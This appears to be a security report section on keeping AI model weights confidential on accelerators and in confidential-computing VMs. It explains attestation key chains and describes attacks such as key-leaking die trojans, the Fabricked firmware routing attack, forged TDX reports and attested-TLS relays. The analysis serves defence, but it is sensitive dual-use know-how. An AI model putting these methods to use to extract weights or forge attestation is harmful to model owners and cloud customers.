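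### A malicious circuit in the compute die

GuardNN (Hua et al.) requires a trusted company to design and manufacture the accelerator, and assumes that nobody can observe or change what happens inside it. Otherwise, a malicious circuit in the die could read the decrypted weights, the users' inputs and the keys, and could change a weight after the tag check.

Getting 14 GB of weights out of the chip unnoticed would be difficult, but a malicious circuit only has to leak the memory key, which may be as short as 16 bytes. It could leak one bit of the key with each answer by delaying some answers by a few microseconds. After 128 answers, anyone who had timed them and had a copy of the encrypted DRAM could decrypt the whole model. A malicious circuit in the random number generator wouldn't have to send anything, because it could make the generator produce keys that look random but that the attacker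 can predict.

None of this would show up in the memory, because ciphertext made with a predictable key looks as random as any other, and all the tags match because the die computes them. Attestation wouldn't reveal the circuit either, because the altered chip would sign its report with a genuine key.

### Following the keys

Gu and colleagues reconstructed the chain of keys in an H100. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private identity key into the chip's fuses, where only one security processor on the GPU can read it. A chain of certificates links the matching public key to NVIDIA's root certificate. When the GPU starts, it combines the secret in its fuses with hashes of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports.

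A verifier checks the signature and the five certificates in the chain, and asks NVIDIA's servers whether the certificates are still valid. It then compares the measurements with reference values, which NVIDIA also signs. Once the virtual machine and the GPU have passed, the owner can release the key to the weights file, as NVIDIA describes. Someone could leak or misuse a key at each step:

| Key | Who could leak or misuse it | What would follow |
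|---|---|---|
| Identity key fused into the GPU | NVIDIA, a contractor that programs the fuses, or a circuit on the die | Another machine could pose as this GPU |
| Key that signs the certificates | NVIDIA, or someone who steals the key | Fake GPUs would pass as genuine |
| Keys that sign firmware and reference values | NVIDIA, or someone who steals the keys | Firmware that copies weights would pass every check |
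| Attestation keys of the CPU and GPU | Anyone who extracts one | The owner would release the weights to the wrong machine |
| Session keys for the PCIe link | Software in the virtual machine, or a faulty random number generator | The host could decrypt the weights on their way to the GPU |
| Key to the weights file | The owner's key server, or software in the virtual machine | Anyone with the file could read the model |
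| Memory keys | A circuit on the die, or a faulty random number generator | A copy of the DRAM would become readable |

NVIDIA alone controls the items in the first three rows. An insider with access to the signing keys could approve firmware that copies weights and publish matching reference values. Census Labs tested an H100 with Intel's TDX on Google's cloud and found that the main attestation steps worked as expected. But outsiders couldn't verify the firmware at the root of the chain, and the way reports are signed concentrated trust in the vendors.

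If a fused key leaks, NVIDIA can't replace it and can only revoke the certificate, which ends that GPU's use for confidential work. A leaked attestation key should do less lasting damage, because new firmware changes the measurements and therefore the key. Even after a firmware update, the old key could probably sign convincing reports until NVIDIA revoked its certificate.

### Three ways to deliver the weights

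GuardNN has the shortest chain of trust. The user agrees on a session key directly with the accelerator, so host software never handles readable weights. Hua and colleagues couldn't demonstrate the whole chain because their FPGA had no secure way to prove to a remote user which circuit it was running. Their prototype therefore mainly shows that the design functions.

With NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, the weights pass through a virtual machine in readable form. The owner therefore also has to trust the CPU maker and all the software in that virtual machine. The third case is an edge device whose developer encrypts the weights in advance:

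| | GuardNN | NVIDIA's confidential mode | ST's edge processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the weights | The user, directly to the accelerator | A confidential virtual machine | The developer, as an encrypted file |
| Check before delivery | The accelerator's certificate | Reports from the CPU and GPU | None described |
| Where the weights are readable | The accelerator die | The CPU, the GPU die and its HBM | The processor and the developer's computer |
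| Key that protects the accelerator's memory | New and random for each session | None for the HBM | Chosen by the developer |
| Who must be trusted | The accelerator's maker | NVIDIA, the CPU maker and the virtual machine's software | ST and the developer |

STMicroelectronics' *ST Neural-ART NPU*, a guide for developers, describes weight encryption on a microcontroller with a built-in neural processor. ST's tools encrypt the weights before the developer loads them into external flash memory. On the device, a trusted application sets a 128-bit key, and the processor decrypts the weights as it fetches them. Decryption adds only three or four clock cycles of delay.

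The guide leaves key management to the developer. ST's test project uses a default key printed in the guide, AABBCCDD repeated four times, so a developer who forgot to change it would ship weights that anyone could decrypt. The encryption tool also leaves a readable copy of the weights on the developer's computer. If every device uses the same key, a thief who extracts it from one device can decrypt later updates as well.

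Updating a model may also leak information. Encrypting data twice with the same settings returns the original, as it would if the cipher XORed the data with a pad. If it does, loading a new model at the same addresses under the same key would reuse the pad and leak the XOR of the two models. One of the settings, an encryption ID, could change with each new model, but ST's current software fixes it at zero. A developer can prevent the leak by changing the key with every update.

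ST's processor protects less data than GuardNN does. It can't encrypt activations on the fly, and the guide describes no tags. Some layers run on the microcontroller's ordinary CPU, which can't decrypt weights, so the neural processor first writes decrypted copies to activation memory. If that memory is outside the chip, someone probing the bus could read them.

### Attacks on the server's CPU

An attacker who wants a model's weights can target the confidential virtual machine that handles them before they reach the GPU. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) attacked such virtual machines on AMD processors using only software. AMD builds its server processors from several dies, and an interconnect called Infinity Fabric routes each memory request to DRAM or to a device. The motherboard's firmware sets up part of this routing at every boot. AMD treats the firmware as untrusted and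 relies on a security processor inside the chip to lock the settings afterwards.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the untrusted firmware itself has to request the lock, so a malicious version can simply leave the requests out. The attack then works as follows:

1. The security processor starts to fill in a table in DRAM that controls access to each page of memory.
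2. The malicious firmware has changed the routing, so these writes go to a device address and never reach the DRAM.
3. The security processor reports success, although the table is still empty.
4. The hypervisor can now read and write the protected virtual machine's memory.

The effect resembles DDRop's dropped writes, but the attacker needs no hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack succeeded every time. Schlüter and colleagues used it to switch a virtual machine into debug mode after attestation, which would let a host copy weights before they reach the GPU. They also forged attestation reports, which could trick an owner into releasing the weight key to a malicious virtual machine.

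AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10 and mentions only a risk to integrity, while the researchers report that they could also read memory. The score is low partly because the attacker needs administrative privileges. But a cloud provider has these privileges on all its machines, and confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from an attacker who has them.

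AMD released fixes for its main server processors in November and December 2025 and lists the firmware versions that an owner should require in an attestation report. An unpatched machine shouldn't be able to fake the newer version, because AMD derives the signing key from the version number as well as the chip's secrets.

In *BREAKFAST*, a later attack on SEV-SNP, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) made the security processor write values they chose, again by changing how the chip routes memory requests. The Hacker News reports that AMD lists fixes dated August 12 for two more attacks, Mior and Skyfall, but plans to give server makers the full platform firmware only in November and December. Owners who rely on patches may therefore have to wait months before their cloud provider can install them.

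#### Forged TDX reports

On Intel processors, Chuang and colleagues used their TEE.fail board to extract the key a CPU uses to certify its attestation keys. They could then sign any TDX report on any computer. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a test in which a report with nonsensical measurements passed at Intel's highest trust level.

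Chuang and colleagues also presented an NVIDIA attestation report from another computer as their own. This let an application that serves a language model pass NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection. The GPU's report was genuine, but the owner relies on software in the virtual machine to confirm that the GPU is attached to that machine. An attacker with a forged TDX report can replace that software.

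An owner who trusted these forged reports would release the weight key to an ordinary computer. Locks and guards at the owner's usual datacenter wouldn't help, because the attacker can extract a key from a CPU elsewhere. De Meulemeester and colleagues showed a related forgery with DDRop, making a virtual machine with a backdoor report the measurements of a legitimate one.

Intel (2025) kept TEE.fail out of scope, and Chuang and colleagues report that the company can't change the memory encryption engine with an update. AMD plans no mitigations, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Another physical attack could run an attacker's code on AMD's security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* puts that attack outside the threat model too, but lists updates against it.

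### Connecting to the wrong machine

Even if attestation works perfectly, an owner can still send secrets to the wrong computer. Many systems combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic. Ordinary TLS uses a certificate to prove which server has answered. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines two attested versions of TLS that send attestation evidence instead of that certificate, so the client learns which software the server runs but not whose server it is.

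An attacker can therefore divert the connection to a different machine that passes the same checks. That machine still protects the data unless the attacker can break into it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diversion is a threat only when physical attacks on that machine are feasible. For example, an attacker could divert an owner's connection to a server with a memory interposer and recover the weights there.

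In a relay attack, the client checks evidence from a genuine machine but encrypts its data for the attacker's machine. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection during the TLS handshake and found that none prevented relays. Their model includes an attacker who has obtained the private key that the virtual machine uses for its connections, so not every eavesdropper could carry out this attack.

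The evidence has to include a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. The researchers recommend attesting after the connection is in place, and Sardar (2026) listed no known attacks on this approach in March. The vendors' responses varied:

- Cocos AI, which first heard of the relay flaw in October 2025, published an advisory in March 2026. In Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* it acknowledges the limits of its design and sets out plans to fix them.
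- Privasys moved two of its implementations to attestation after the connection is established, in September 2026.
- Edgeless Systems published advisories in July and August 2026, but the researchers' September draft still lists its product Contrast as vulnerable.
- Meta's system also remains vulnerable, according to the same draft. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies it as Private Processing, which handles WhatsApp data.

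The danger to weights depends on how the owner delivers the key. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) argues that the hardware's root of trust is intact and recommends attesting a machine before sending it secrets. He works for Anjuna, whose product already does this. He is right that the TLS flaw lies in the protocol, but Fabricked and TEE.fail show that an owner can't simply trust the hardware's reports either.

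*TEE Anchor* proposes proving which organisation holds a machine, and Chuang and colleagues suggest checking its location or accepting only CPUs known to be in secure places. These measures would make diversion and forged reports much less useful to an outsider, but they don't protect a model's owner from the organisation that runs the machine. An owner who sends a model to a client's premises would again have to trust the client.

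### Random numbers and firmware signatures

A secure protocol can't make up for predictable keys. Sardar and colleagues point to a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, whose random number instruction could return values that weren't random enough while signalling success. If a fault left only 32 unpredictable bits in a 128-bit key, an attacker would have to try at most about 4.3 billion keys, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. The attestation report would still look normal because it can include a public key without showing how the virtual machine generated the private one.

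GuardNN is especially sensitive to repeated keys because it resets its counters to zero at the start of each session. If a faulty generator produced the same key twice, the second session would reuse the first session's pads. An accelerator could guard against this by keeping a session number in permanent storage and mixing it into each new key.

Firmware signatures can also fail. According to Unmitigated Risk, Google found in 2025 that AMD used an insecure hash to check signatures on microcode, the updatable low-level code inside a CPU, so an attacker could load malicious microcode. AMD rated the flaw 7.2 and issued updates. AMD (2026) disclosed that a privileged attacker might switch on a debug interface inside its EPYC chips, a flaw it rated 8.7. Even a sound signature proves only that the vendor approved the firmware, which may still contain mistakes like these.

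### Power and timing

GuardNN does not cover leakage through power consumption and electromagnetic signals. In its guide, ST states that there is no easy way to retrieve decrypted data from inside its processor and mentions the lack of debug access, but does not discuss power measurements. Such measurements are a realistic threat to an edge device because a thief can take it to a laboratory and run it for weeks.

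Anyone who recovers the short encryption key on the chip can decrypt all the weights. Power analysis can recover the key by averaging power measurements over many operations with known inputs. Reading a 14 GB model once takes 875 million AES operations, and in counter mode an attacker may know the input to each one. The encryption engine therefore needs its own protection against power analysis.

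Timing is easier to control on an accelerator with a fixed schedule, as in GuardNN, than on a GPU that runs arbitrary programs. For CPUs, Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights without a key by watching how encrypted memory changed. Counter-mode encryption with fresh version numbers would remove the repeated ciphertexts that such attacks use, but not differences in timing or power.

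### Ways to check the chip

Publishing a design lets outsiders look for mistakes. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study both AMD and Intel, but Intel's check of its interconnect is proprietary and undocumented, so they gave up on Intel. AMD had published much of its start-up code, and a comment in that code revealed how the security processor locks the routing settings. The lack of a similar attack on Intel is therefore weak evidence that Intel's check is better. Even with an open design, a factory could add a circuit that isn't in the published files.

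To find such a circuit, inspectors could remove a chip's layers one by one, photograph them and compare them with the approved layout. This destroys the chip, so the inspection can only provide evidence about other chips from the same factory. If 1% of GPUs had an extra circuit, opening 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At $30,000 each, those 300 GPUs would cost $9 million. If the attacker altered only the few GPUs meant for one customer, random inspection would almost certainly miss them.

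Split manufacturing makes it harder to add a useful trojan. One factory makes the transistors and another adds the wiring above them, so the first doesn't know exactly what each part of the circuit will do and would struggle to find the key register or the multipliers. But the customer gets no proof that the finished chip is clean, and the method doesn't help if the malicious circuit is already in the design or if the two factories work together.

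A second vendor could check the attestation reports. Intel's Trust Authority verifies TDX reports itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service and passes on the result. An independent verifier could check the certificates and measurements directly, which would expose a dishonest or hacked verification service. It would still depend on NVIDIA's keys and reference values, so it couldn't be used to confirm that the GPU's own reports were true.

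An owner could also run some requests on another vendor's accelerator and compare the answers. Small differences from rounding are normal, but a large difference would suggest that one of the chips had changed the weights or the arithmetic. If the owner rechecked 1% of requests at random, a trojan that corrupted a single answer would have a 99% chance of escaping detection, while one that corrupted 300 would have about a 5% chance. Comparing answers would not detect a trojan that copied weights without changing any answers.
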